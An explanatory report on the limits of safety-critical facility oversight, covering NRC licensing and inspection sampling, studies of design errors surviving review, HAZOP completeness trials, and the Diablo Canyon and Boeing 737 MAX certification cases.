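# How well licensing reviews and periodic inspections catch hazards in safety-critical facilities

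## What do licensing reviews and periodic inspections do, and what counts as a miss?

Nuclear plants, large dams and passenger aircraft can kill many people at once when they fail, and most countries require a regulator's permission to operate one. In a licensing review, called certification in aviation, the regulator's staff examine the design and the owner's analysis of what could go wrong before the facility may operate. In a periodic inspection, they examine a facility that is already running, either on a schedule or unannounced. Both checks are meant to find hazards, which are anything about a facility or its surroundings that could lead to serious harm, such as a crack in a pipe, a mistake in a calculation, or a river that can rise higher than the designers assumed.

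### The life of a licence

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civil reactors. The main part of the application is a safety analysis report, which describes the design, lists the accidents that might happen and calculates the consequences of each. NRC reviewers check the report against a manual called the Standard Review Plan, whose main purpose, according to a draft introduction by the NRC (1996), is to keep staff reviews uniform and of good quality. If something is unclear, they send written questions, and the company answers them or changes the design. The reviewers repeat some of the calculations but not the whole analysis. The NRC calls the review "an audit of the applicant's analysis", and a reviewer may skip parts of the manual if a manager agrees and the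 reviewer documents the scope. A committee of outside experts also reads the application and gives advice.

Most of the plants now running were licensed in two steps, which Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The company first received a construction permit and then, once the plant was built, a licence to load fuel and operate. For the permit, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, but not final technical data. It let builders start while safety questions were still open, to allow time to settle them. Officials knew this was disputable, and it meant that some of the hardest questions came up after the concrete had set. A newer route combines both permissions in one licence, and the NRC must then find that the finished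 plant meets acceptance criteria before fuel is loaded. Inspectors visit the site during construction on either route.

A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Nuclear Power* (2013) that renewal deals mainly with ageing equipment, because the NRC relies on its continuing inspections to cover the rest. The NRC does not review the whole original design again for renewal.

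At least two resident inspectors work at each plant. They watch the control room, sit in on the operator's meetings and walk through the buildings. The agency discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend and, according to the NRC (2022), lets them stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Specialists from regional offices join them for team inspections of subjects such as fire protection and engineering.

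A problem that an inspector notices becomes a "finding" if the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard, for a reason it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected, and the failure is more than minor. The NRC rates each finding's risk by colour, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. It uses these colours, along with figures that the operator reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to place each reactor in one of five performance categories. Reactors in worse categories get more inspection, and the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of a reactor in the worst one. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) counted more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005. About 97% were green, 86 were white, and 12 were yellow or red.

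The NRC has recently cut this programme back. Routine inspection used to take about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed cutting this to 1,245 hours, citing the plants' improved record and calls from Congress and the President for lighter regulation. The commissioners agreed in March 2026, with amendments set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Engineering inspections, in which teams look for hidden design flaws, had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed a 175-hour visit every year, but the commissioners chose one every three years, or about 58 hours a year. The staff had listed as one drawback of smaller teams that "some latent issues may be missed".

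They had also wanted to end a separate team inspection of each operator's corrective action programme, the system a plant uses to log and fix its own problems. Over ten years inspectors had made 972 findings under that procedure. Twelve were white, and all twelve came from inspectors doing daily rounds and following up single problems rather than from the team visits. The commissioners kept the team but made it smaller and sent it every three years.

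Regulation of dams and aircraft follows the same outline but divides the work differently. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates many US hydropower dams and sends its own engineers to inspect them, but owners of the larger or more dangerous dams must also hire an independent engineer to examine them every five years. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft, and the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Airlines then inspect their own aircraft, and the agency inspects the airlines. One certificate covers every aircraft built to the design, so a hazard missed during certification is present in the whole fleet.

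### What the regulator never looks at

IRDP's *G-OV-I General Guidance on the Conduct of Inspection*, a guide for nuclear regulators, says that inspections "only sample ongoing activities", and they do not guarantee that the operator does everything properly. The NRC's current manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), tells inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure and to choose them by risk. Inspectors rely on risk models, which estimate how much each failure would add to the chance of an accident. According to the manual, rankings of this sort may include little about external events such as floods, and they do not fully capture the importance of passive parts, such as walls and pipes, which do their job without moving. Inspectors will seldom check a part that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

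The regulator relies on the operator for everything outside the sample, and it tries to reward honesty. If the operator finds a green problem first and is already dealing with it, the NRC does not count it when judging the plant.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, once tried to estimate how many problems go unfound because inspectors examine only some of a plant's work. It guessed that inspectors look at perhaps one task in 20, so it multiplied the 846 green findings of 2011 by 19 and got 16,074 more that a full examination might have turned up. This method assumes that the unexamined tasks resemble the examined ones. They probably do not, since inspectors go where they expect trouble, and that would make the estimate too high. The method also assumes that inspectors catch every problem in the tasks they examine, which would make the estimate too low. The one-in-20 figure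 is itself a guess. It would not be safe to base further conclusions on these numbers, but most of the work in a plant does take place without an inspector watching.

A less obvious limit comes from the design basis, the set of conditions and events that a facility is designed to withstand and on which its licence rests. Suppose the design basis includes a five-metre flood and the plant has a six-metre wall. Inspectors who find the wall sound have confirmed that the plant meets its design basis, but their procedure may never require them to check whether five metres was the right number. NRC engineering inspections have moved further from such questions since the 1990s. NRC staff write that the emphasis has shifted from compliance with the original design basis to how well operators maintain the equipment that matters most for risk.

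### Three ways to miss a hazard

A check misses a hazard when the hazard is present during the check and remains afterwards with nobody dealing with it. This can happen in three ways, which an imaginary plant on a river can illustrate.

- **The hazard lay outside what the reviewers examined.** An old drain runs under the pump building and would let river water in. It appears on no current drawing and in no inspection procedure. Inspectors visit the building every year and never see it.
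- **The reviewers examined it and did not recognise it.** A reviewer reads the calculation for the bolts that hold a cooling pump in an earthquake. The engineer who wrote it used the strength of a better steel than the plant bought. The page looks like a hundred others, and the reviewer approves it.
- **Somebody recognised it and nobody acted.** A new study puts the highest likely flood at seven metres, a metre above the wall. The operator reports this, the regulator agrees, and the two settle on a higher wall within four years. The flood comes in the third.

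Each miss needed a different remedy. A larger sample might have found the drain, but it would not have fixed the wall. The reviewer needed more time to check the bolts, or a second calculation to compare. Dealing with the flood hazard required someone with the power and the will to shut the plant until the wall was raised.

Many of the most important cases involve a known hazard, meaning one that was on record, or that some person or organisation knew about, before the review that failed to deal with it. The regulator may not have known about it when making its decision. The flood was plainly a known hazard, and the drain may have been one too, if a retired foreman remembers digging it.

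A regulator may recognise a hazard, judge the risk small and decide to accept it. Safety regulation would be impossible without such decisions, and most of them lead to no harm. If harm follows, the same decision looks like a miss. Whether it was one depends on what the regulator could have known at the time, which is difficult to reconstruct once everyone knows the outcome.

### Why success is hard to measure

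The worst accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that a system of checks works well. Suppose the chance of a serious reactor accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year with good inspection, and twice that with poor inspection. The NRC recently counted 94 plants in its programme. If we count one reactor for each, the chance of seeing no accident in ten years would be about 91% with good inspection and 83% with poor inspection.

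Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many hazards there are. Regulators see only the number of findings, which is roughly the number of hazards present multiplied by the share that inspectors find and record. If findings fall by half, the plants may have become safer or the inspectors may have caught a smaller share of the hazards, and regulators cannot tell which from the count alone.

Four kinds of evidence get around parts of this problem, and the weakness of each is different.

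Regulators' own statistics are the only source that covers whole industries for decades. They can show which types of problem recur and how long some of them went unnoticed, but they are a poor measure of hazards. GAO found that the NRC region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most low-level findings, which is hard to explain by the condition of the plants alone. Findings fell to a low point in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors away. Definitions also change. Under the criteria that the commissioners approved in 2026, a problem with safety equipment generally counts only if it actually affected how the equipment performs; a loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable is minor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's note on the revised manual, describes new numerical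 thresholds early in the screening, so counts from before and after the change will not be comparable. A finding also requires something that the operator could reasonably have foreseen, so a danger that nobody expected may never be counted.

The NRC staff knew of most of these problems and gave more weight to other data series. Events that the agency classes as precursors of a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. These measures are better because they depend less on an inspector's judgement. They are good evidence that the plants run more smoothly, but much weaker evidence about design flaws that would matter only in an earthquake or flood that has not happened.

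In trials with planted or known defects, experimenters know the number and location of the defects. They count how many the inspectors find and calculate the probability of detection, which is the chance that one inspection finds a given kind of defect when it is present. These trials are a good way to measure how often inspectors fail to recognize a defect, but they cannot show how often inspectors look in the wrong place, because the experimenter chooses where they look. Inspectors who know they are being tested may also take more care than usual.

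In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which facilities are inspected, or which kind of inspector they get, and compare the results. This is the best way to learn whether inspection causes an improvement. But no regulator will randomly leave half its reactors uninspected, so the experiments cover more common harms, such as workplace injuries and pollution. Applying their findings to rare disasters requires a separate argument.

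Accident inquiries show who knew what and when, which other kinds of evidence do not. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Japanese parliament's investigation concluded that the damage was avoidable and that failed oversight was partly to blame, as GAO reports. Only an inquiry with access to files and witnesses can establish this. But inquiries cover plants where something went wrong and leave out those where the same weakness did no harm. Suppose a regulator sets aside 1,000 warnings in a decade and one of them comes true. The inquiry will find that warning, and it will seem obvious in hindsight. Judging whether the regulator was careless would require reading the other 999 as the regulator read them at the time, which hardly anyone does.

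Selection also distorts the apparent balance among the three kinds of miss. Investigators can trace a warning that somebody wrote down, but they have no record of a drain that nobody knew about until water comes in through it. Inquiries will therefore tend to make ignored warnings look like a larger share of all misses than they are, and counting famous accidents cannot correct for this.

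## How many design errors survive the review before operation?

NRC reviewers check only part of an application, so some design errors should get past them into the finished plant. The best record of how many comes from the 1980s and 1990s, when operators had to report such errors if they found them later. In *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Lloyd, Boardman and Pullani (2000), of the NRC's research office, counted more than 3,100 of these reports from 1985 to 1997, or about 240 a year, all from plants that had passed a licensing review.

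### What the operators reported

Under the rules of the time, an American operator had to file an event report if it found its plant seriously degraded, outside its design basis, in an unanalysed condition that significantly compromised safety, or in a condition its procedures did not cover. Lloyd and colleagues called any such case a design-basis issue. For 1997, they read every event report, then reread their selection to remove cases that were really broken equipment, missed tests or poor maintenance. They also left out some groups that might technically have qualified, such as minor departures from the fire rules. For earlier years, they searched a database by reporting category, after checking that the same search gave a total close to their hand count for 1997. They counted a flaw twice if two reactors at one site shared it.

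In 1997 the 110 operating plants filed 1,975 event reports, and 563 of them, about 29%, involved a design-basis issue. Operators often gave several causes. Design errors that had been in the plant since it was licensed contributed to 70% of the 563, or roughly 390 cases. Other causes were faulty procedures (28%), human error (23%), poor control of work (15%) and later modifications (14%).

Some of these mistakes would have been very hard to find on paper. In 1997, workers at the Big Rock Point plant tested a circuit breaker and it would not reset. The drawings showed a breaker with both thermal and magnetic trips and would have looked correct to a reviewer, but the installed breaker had only a magnetic trip. A fault in unimportant equipment could therefore have cut power to a valve for the emergency sprays. The operator blamed the mismatch on weak design control before 1976.

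At Haddam Neck the error was in the design itself. Engineers realised that restarting the pumps after a power cut could send a damaging shock through the pipe that carries cooling water for the used-fuel pool. The original designers had not thought of this, but a reviewer could have found the problem by asking what happens when the power comes back.

The reports were spread very unevenly, with an average of 5.1 per plant and a median of 3. Twenty plants reported none, while Crystal River 3 reported 37, and six plants accounted for 28% of the total. Plants licensed between 1964 and 1974 averaged 6.1, compared with 3.6 for those licensed from 1985 onwards. Lloyd and colleagues attribute this to missing or less rigorous design records at the older plants, and to different design codes and calculation methods. Licensing reviews may also have improved, but this comparison is poor evidence of that,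 because the NRC regions with more old plants also spent more hours inspecting engineering.

### Had the errors been there all along?

The number of reports rose sharply twice. It was between 155 and 184 a year from 1985 to 1987, then jumped to 254 in 1988 and 251 in 1989, soon after the NRC began sending teams to examine whether safety systems would work as designed. The second rise was larger, from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. (Lloyd and colleagues also give 194 as the highest figure for 1985–1995, which contradicts their own numbers for 1988 and 1989.)

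The second rise followed trouble at Millstone, a plant in Connecticut. According to GAO's *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, testimony from early 1999, the NRC learned in 1993 that the owner had refuelled one reactor in a way that its safety analysis and licence did not allow. More design problems came to light there and at other plants in 1995. In October 1996 the NRC wrote to every operator asking how it ensured that its plant stayed within its design basis, and it also sent out more design teams.

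Lloyd and colleagues read the replies from 27 sites and found that no operator claimed to have reviewed all its safety systems. NRC teams later found design problems that affected safety at plants whose owners said they had reviewed the design basis.

The errors had probably been in the plants for years and were reported when somebody looked for them. At Pilgrim, for example, 17 of the 21 design-basis issues reported from 1990 to 1997 came in 1997, many as a direct result of an in-depth NRC inspection. Four of the twenty plants that reported no issues in 1997 had a comprehensive design inspection that year, and the inspectors noted some potential issues there too, which they left open for further review. The NRC had previously given good engineering ratings to most of the plants with large counts, apparently in some cases because inspectors had not looked very hard.

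The plants probably had not suddenly got worse, either. The NRC classed 28 events as precursors of a serious accident in 1990 and 5 in 1997, although changes in the agency's method explain part of the fall.

The statistical evidence that more inspection leads to more reports is weaker than it first appears. Across sites, the number of reports in 1995–1997 correlated with hours of engineering inspection at 0.73. But the NRC chose plants for its new design inspections partly because of poor ratings and known problems, so reports may have led to more inspection as well as inspection leading to more reports. The calculation also excluded sites with five or fewer reports. Lloyd and colleagues add that 13 of the 20 plants with no reports had received fewer inspection hours than the median, but chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in eight.

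Operators may also have become more willing to report problems. From 1990 to 1993, NRC teams carried out 75 inspections of electrical systems and identified 620 design-basis issues, many of which apparently never appeared in an event report. If operators had reported in 1992 as they did in 1997, the earlier counts would have been higher and the rise smaller, but the errors would be just as old.

The causes that operators reported may also be biased, because operators chose them and it is easier to blame a designer who left decades ago than one's own staff. But Lloyd and colleagues reviewed the notices that the NRC sends to the whole industry, and concluded that most of the design problems described there had existed since the plants first started up. It seems safe to say that most of the errors were old, even if the 70% figure is not exact.

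Operators credited NRC inspectors with only 41 of the 563 discoveries. Another 113 came from operators' own design reviews, 70 from following up NRC notices and 14 from industry initiatives. Operators did not report how they found 206 of the errors. The remaining 119 were found by accident, during an operating problem or a routine job.

Finding an error at one plant did not remove it from the others. In May 1988 the NRC warned that loose insulation could block the strainers through which emergency pumps draw water after a pipe breaks. By May 1997 it had issued eleven notices and bulletins about this problem, and in 2000 it had still not resolved it for pressurised-water reactors, the more common type in the United States.

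### How many of them mattered

Most of the reported issues posed little danger. Lloyd and colleagues checked 449 of the 563 issues against a table of the systems that matter most to accident risk in each type of reactor. They called an issue potentially significant if it affected a listed system in a way relevant to why that system was listed. Ninety-nine issues (22%), including the Big Rock Point breaker, met this test. The other 350, including the Haddam Neck pipe, carried minimal risk or none, and some were only gaps in the paperwork.

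The test counted too many cases because the table includes systems that matter at only some plants. A fuller analysis would have removed many of the 99. No emergency had required the affected equipment while the fault was present. Something had failed or degraded in 13 cases, and might have done so under certain conditions in the other 86. Lloyd and colleagues do not say how many of the 99 dated from licensing. If the share was again 70%, about 70 did, or fewer than one per plant that year.

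The NRC's precursor programme counts only events in which, given what had gone wrong, the chance of severe damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million. Only three of the 563 qualified, but they were three of just five precursors that year. Five events are too few to support a general claim about proportions. Over 1992–1997, three of the 14 events with a chance of at least one in 10,000 involved a design-basis issue. At Haddam Neck in 1996, for instance, the operator reported that pumps needed to recirculate cooling water after a pipe break might not have had enough pressure at their inlets to work properly.

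People at the NRC disagreed about what to conclude. GAO reports that the NRC inspected the design of 26 plants, decided that the industry had no serious safety problems and planned no more inspections of that type. The NRC's Chairman objected that the results applied only to certain plants, and that other inspections had found design problems at Millstone, Crystal River 3, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee. The NRC had also taken enforcement action at five of the 26 plants because it lacked assurance that their safety systems would work as intended, and the owner of one of the five, D.C. Cook, had shut it down. The Chairman's objection is hard to answer, because the errors are so unevenly spread that an industry average is a poor guide to the worst plants. Crystal River 3 alone had ten of the 99 potentially significant issues.

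The 22% also leaves out 114 issues involving earthquakes or fire, a fifth of the total. Lloyd and colleagues did not rank them because the available methods of calculating their risk were too uncertain. Including them would put the potentially significant share of all 563 issues between 18%, if none of the 114 qualified, and 38%, if all did. The earthquake and fire issues deserve particular care because a support too weak for an earthquake may show no sign of trouble until one comes. Lloyd and colleagues also did not try to assess the danger of several systems being outside their design basis at once, which had gone on for years at some plants.

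None of this gives a catch rate for the licensing review, meaning the share of all the errors present that reviewers caught. Lloyd and colleagues counted only errors that got through the review and that somebody later noticed. They had no count of the mistakes that applicants corrected after a reviewer's question, or of those still undiscovered in 1997. Suppose that 3,000 errors survived licensing across the industry. The reports are equally consistent with reviewers having caught 1,000 errors, a quarter of the total, or 27,000, nine in ten.

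### How complete are hazard searches?

One way to estimate how many design errors a review misses is to have two teams search the same design separately and compare their lists. Another is to record which hazards appear once the plant is operating. Both methods have been tried on the hazard studies that companies carry out during design, but only a few times, and none of the trials described here tested a regulator's review. The trials are relevant to licensing only indirectly, because a reviewer who starts from the applicant's list of hazards starts with the same omissions.

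The usual method is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team applies a set of guide words, such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse", to each pipe and vessel. For a cooling-water pipe, the team would use "less" to ask what could reduce the flow, what would happen next and whether anything would warn the operator.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, studied two companies competing for a British defence contract. Both were developing equipment for a land vehicle to the same requirement and safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work. An independent safety auditor matched the two companies' lists of hazards against each other halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor repeated the matching at the end without seeing the first result.

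The researchers then estimated the total number of hazards with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. By the end, the second company had found 35 of the first company's 40 hazards, or 87.5%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its list of 41 was 87.5% of the total, which makes the total about 47. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of hazards both companies found.

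| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated share found by company 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by company 2 | 49% | 87.5% |

(The midway figures leave out some optional extras that the customer later dropped.)

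The final shares are probably too high. The method assumes that the two searches were independent, but some hazards are obvious to everybody and others obscure. Two teams that find the same easy hazards will agree closely, and the estimate will leave out most of what both missed. The companies also proposed different designs, and some hazards belonged to only one of them, which biases the shares in the other direction. The improvement between the two dates is uncertain too, because a different auditor matched the hazards each time and had to judge, for example, whether "human error" on one list was the same hazard as "inadequate training" on the other. When the companies agreed on a hazard, they gave it the same severity in only 23 of 35 cases.

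Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas. His HAZOP teams found 89% of the hazards that turned up in the experiment and that the method was meant to find. They found 71% of the hazards recorded in accident reports. The second figure is more useful because accident reports can include hazards that no team thought of. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

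Newer evidence adds little. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that audits these studies, describes two HAZOP teams that each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found, but this is a company's brief account of its own experience. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017), Cameron, Mannan and colleagues call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) measured how fully teams at Indonesian oil and gas facilities list existing safeguards, not how many hazards they miss. On the limited evidence available, a competent team may miss between a tenth and a third of the hazards in a design, and more in an early draft.

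Those percentages give every hazard equal weight. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) point out in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* that completeness can mean either the share of hazards found or the share of the expected loss that those hazards account for. If a team finds nine of ten hazards but misses a fire hazard that accounts for most of the expected loss, its analysis is 90% complete by the first measure but less than 50% complete by the second.

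In one study, designers and risk analysts worked together on a HAZOP of a unit at a Danish chemical works that separated methanol from another product by boiling. They then took each step of the operating procedure and asked what would happen if somebody did it too early, too late, in the wrong direction or not at all. By the study's count, this second analysis led to 23 further changes. The HAZOP had missed several of the problems because it was done before the operating procedures were written. Process Improvement Institute still sees this gap, and says that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited fail to cover start-up, shutdown and other non-continuous operations.

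The Danish team had set a rule that no single equipment failure should release liquid. When engineers prepared the unit for operation in November 1980, they found that one faulty circuit in its controller could open the valve at the bottom of the main vessel at any time, even when the vessel was full of boiling methanol. Their meeting records showed that they had noted the problem once before, in general and ambiguous terms. The team had responded by changing other valves and interlocks, but had hesitated to fit a second valve on this line because thick residue might collect in it and freeze.

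## Why are designs approved when someone already knows of the hazard?

The Danish engineers recorded their valve problem and then overlooked it, and the same can happen on much larger projects. A nuclear plant in California and an American airliner both passed official review with serious faults, although the companies already had information that could have revealed those faults. At the plant, nobody seems to have put that information together until after the NRC had issued a licence. Some employees at the aircraft manufacturer had seen signs of danger that never reached the regulator's specialists.

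### What the NRC reviewed at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric had begun building the Diablo Canyon plant on the coast when geologists reported a fault, the Hosgri, a few miles offshore. The company then had to show that the plant could survive a stronger earthquake than the one in its original design, and it reanalysed the plant in the late 1970s. Local opponents fought the result in hearings for years, and much of the argument was about how large an earthquake the fault could produce and how hard the ground would shake.

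Once an earthquake has been chosen for a seismic analysis, engineers build a mathematical model of each building and calculate how its floors would move. They express the result as a response spectrum, a curve that shows the strongest shaking that equipment of each natural frequency would undergo. Other engineers, often at another firm, use these curves to decide how strong the pipes, cabinets and supports must be. If one group passes the wrong information to the next, the supports may be too weak even when everybody agrees about the earthquake.

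The NRC's reviewers relied on PG&E's quality assurance programme rather than repeating all this work. The programme's procedures were meant to ensure that staff and contractors checked calculations and used the right documents. On 17 July 1981 a licensing board, which hears disputed applications, approved the programme and authorised a licence for low-power tests, according to a filing by the plant's opponents, the Joint Intervenors (1983). NRC staff issued the licence on 22 September, allowing PG&E to load fuel and run the reactor at up to 5% of full power.

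### The wrong drawing

Six days later PG&E reported an error. Palladino (1983), the NRC's chairman, told Congress in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns* that engineers had used a Unit 2 drawing to analyse equipment mounted on a steel structure inside Unit 1's containment building. The layouts of the plant's two reactor units are mirror images, so an engineer could have done every calculation correctly and still applied the results to the wrong side of the building.

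PG&E found the mistake while answering a special NRC request for information. It had not yet loaded any fuel and promised to wait. When it began to recheck the seismic design, it found more errors of different kinds. In October, NRC investigators concluded that PG&E's engineers had also underestimated the weight of some safety equipment, which could fall in a major earthquake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* (1981).

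NRC inspectors then visited the offices of PG&E and its seismic consultants, URS/John A. Blume. They found that PG&E had poor control over the design information it exchanged with Blume and over who at PG&E received Blume's results. It also lacked adequate procedures for its other service contractors. These were weaknesses in the programme that the licensing board had approved in July.

The commissioners suspended the licence on 19 November. In the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981), they wrote that some safety equipment might not be properly designed for earthquakes, contrary to statements in PG&E's application. They added that they would not have allowed the licence if they had known this in September.

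Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed that PG&E should recheck the design but dissented from the suspension. He saw little danger to the public because the reactor held no fuel, PG&E had promised in writing not to load any, and two NRC inspectors were at the site. He also objected to letting the plant's opponents comment on who should do the checking and how. The majority gave them and the Governor of California 15 days to comment.

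### What the independent check found

PG&E proposed Teledyne Engineering Services to manage the check, and the NRC accepted the firm in 1982. Three other firms did much of the technical work. One of them, Robert L. Cloud Associates, had started a seismic review for PG&E in 1981. A dispute over how that review was handled made the participants more careful about independence. Under the new rules, the NRC and the opponents could attend the firms' substantive meetings with PG&E.

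The commissioners' order covered seismic work by contractors before June 1978. In a letter of the same date, *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), NRC staff required a second phase covering other contracts and PG&E's own design work.

The firms audited the quality assurance records of PG&E and its contractors. They also examined a sample of the engineering, so that they could find bad work even where the records were in order. They compared equipment in the plant with the drawings and did their own calculations. For piping, they investigated differences of more than 15% even when the stresses were acceptable. If they found a problem that might exist in other systems, they checked those systems too.

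They opened a public file for every possible problem before they knew whether it was real. Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983) sorted 271 of these files as follows.

| Outcome | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: the design appeared to violate a licence criterion | 23 | 9% |
| Combined with one of those findings | 43 | 16% |
| Minor error that broke no design limit | 44 | 16% |
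| Departure from procedure, but no engineering mistake | 60 | 22% |
| None of these, including false alarms | 101 | 37% |

In one finding, 9 of 12 calculations for electrical cable supports used the wrong response spectra. In another, the model of the control-room floor had its supporting walls in the wrong place, and correcting this raised the calculated shaking by more than 15% at some frequencies. One valve was installed horizontally, although the drawings showed it upright.

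The reviewers also found problems unrelated to earthquakes. Some circuits that should have been physically separate were too close together, so one failure could have threatened several of them. The reviewers also found no documented analysis of what a jet of steam or water from a broken pipe would do to safety equipment inside the containment building.

PG&E went beyond the sample and, with the engineering company Bechtel, reviewed the seismic design of all the plant's safety equipment. Palladino called this review unprecedented for a plant already built. Workers added columns, beams and bracing around the reactor, strengthened the building that housed the fuel, and replaced 42 valves in an emergency water system.

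It is less clear how dangerous the original errors were. Teledyne Engineering Services checked whether the design met the licence criteria, and left PG&E to assess what the violations meant for public safety. Engineers normally leave a margin, so a support that fails to meet a criterion may still hold in an earthquake. Some of the changes were upgrades, made because PG&E and the reviewers could not agree on what the old criteria required.

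The most common cause was poor control of information passing between design groups. PG&E had designed the plant for earthquakes twice, using different criteria and methods, and the design work had stretched over 15 years. This was the first nuclear plant PG&E had designed itself, and its document system had not been set up for such a long and complicated job. Design rules were scattered across several documents, some of which nobody had to keep up to date. Simple calculation errors were rare compared with the number of calculations checked.

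An earlier check should have caught some of the mistakes. In 1979 the NRC had told operators to compare their safety piping, as built, with the seismic analysis, but PG&E's drawings from that exercise contained errors. Teledyne counted 15 minor differences between the plant and its design that the exercise should have found. It also identified two of the more serious findings that the exercise might have prevented if done properly.

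The commissioners allowed fuel loading in late 1983. In March 1984 an appeal board ruled in PG&E's favour on design quality. The NRC told Congress, however, that the board had also imposed a condition on the operation of one cooling system and required more analysis of jets from broken pipes. PG&E received its full-power licence that November, more than three years after its first licence.

### How Boeing changed MCAS

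The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilot.

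The first version of MCAS worked only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed, when sensors detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less protection against failure.

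Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to correct this. The new version could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times as far as before. It no longer needed the g-force signal, so one faulty angle sensor could set it off. If the false reading continued, MCAS could move the stabiliser again after the pilot had corrected it.

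Only some staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of this change. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described the change.

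*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, uses Boeing's internal records to show how MCAS was left out of the pilots' manual. On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to allow the omission, and the FAA agreed. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, but his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

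### Delegation and the pilots' four seconds

About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. According to the inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's certification work independently. Boeing had not updated the relevant safety documents as the design changed. The panel believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a special review, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. This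 is a judgement about what people would have done, but the panel's members did similar work themselves.

Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and begin to correct it within about four seconds, an assumption that FAA guidance allowed. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A failed sensor would also set off other alarms, and in both accidents the crews faced a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and height while the nose was going down.

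Boeing already had some evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond. House investigators found a company document about a 2012 simulator test in which the typical response took about four seconds, but one pilot needed more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor. The hazard that later caused both crashes was therefore partly known. Boeing employees had considered the sensor failure and seen what a slow response could do, but the investigators did not show that any one person had connected the two.

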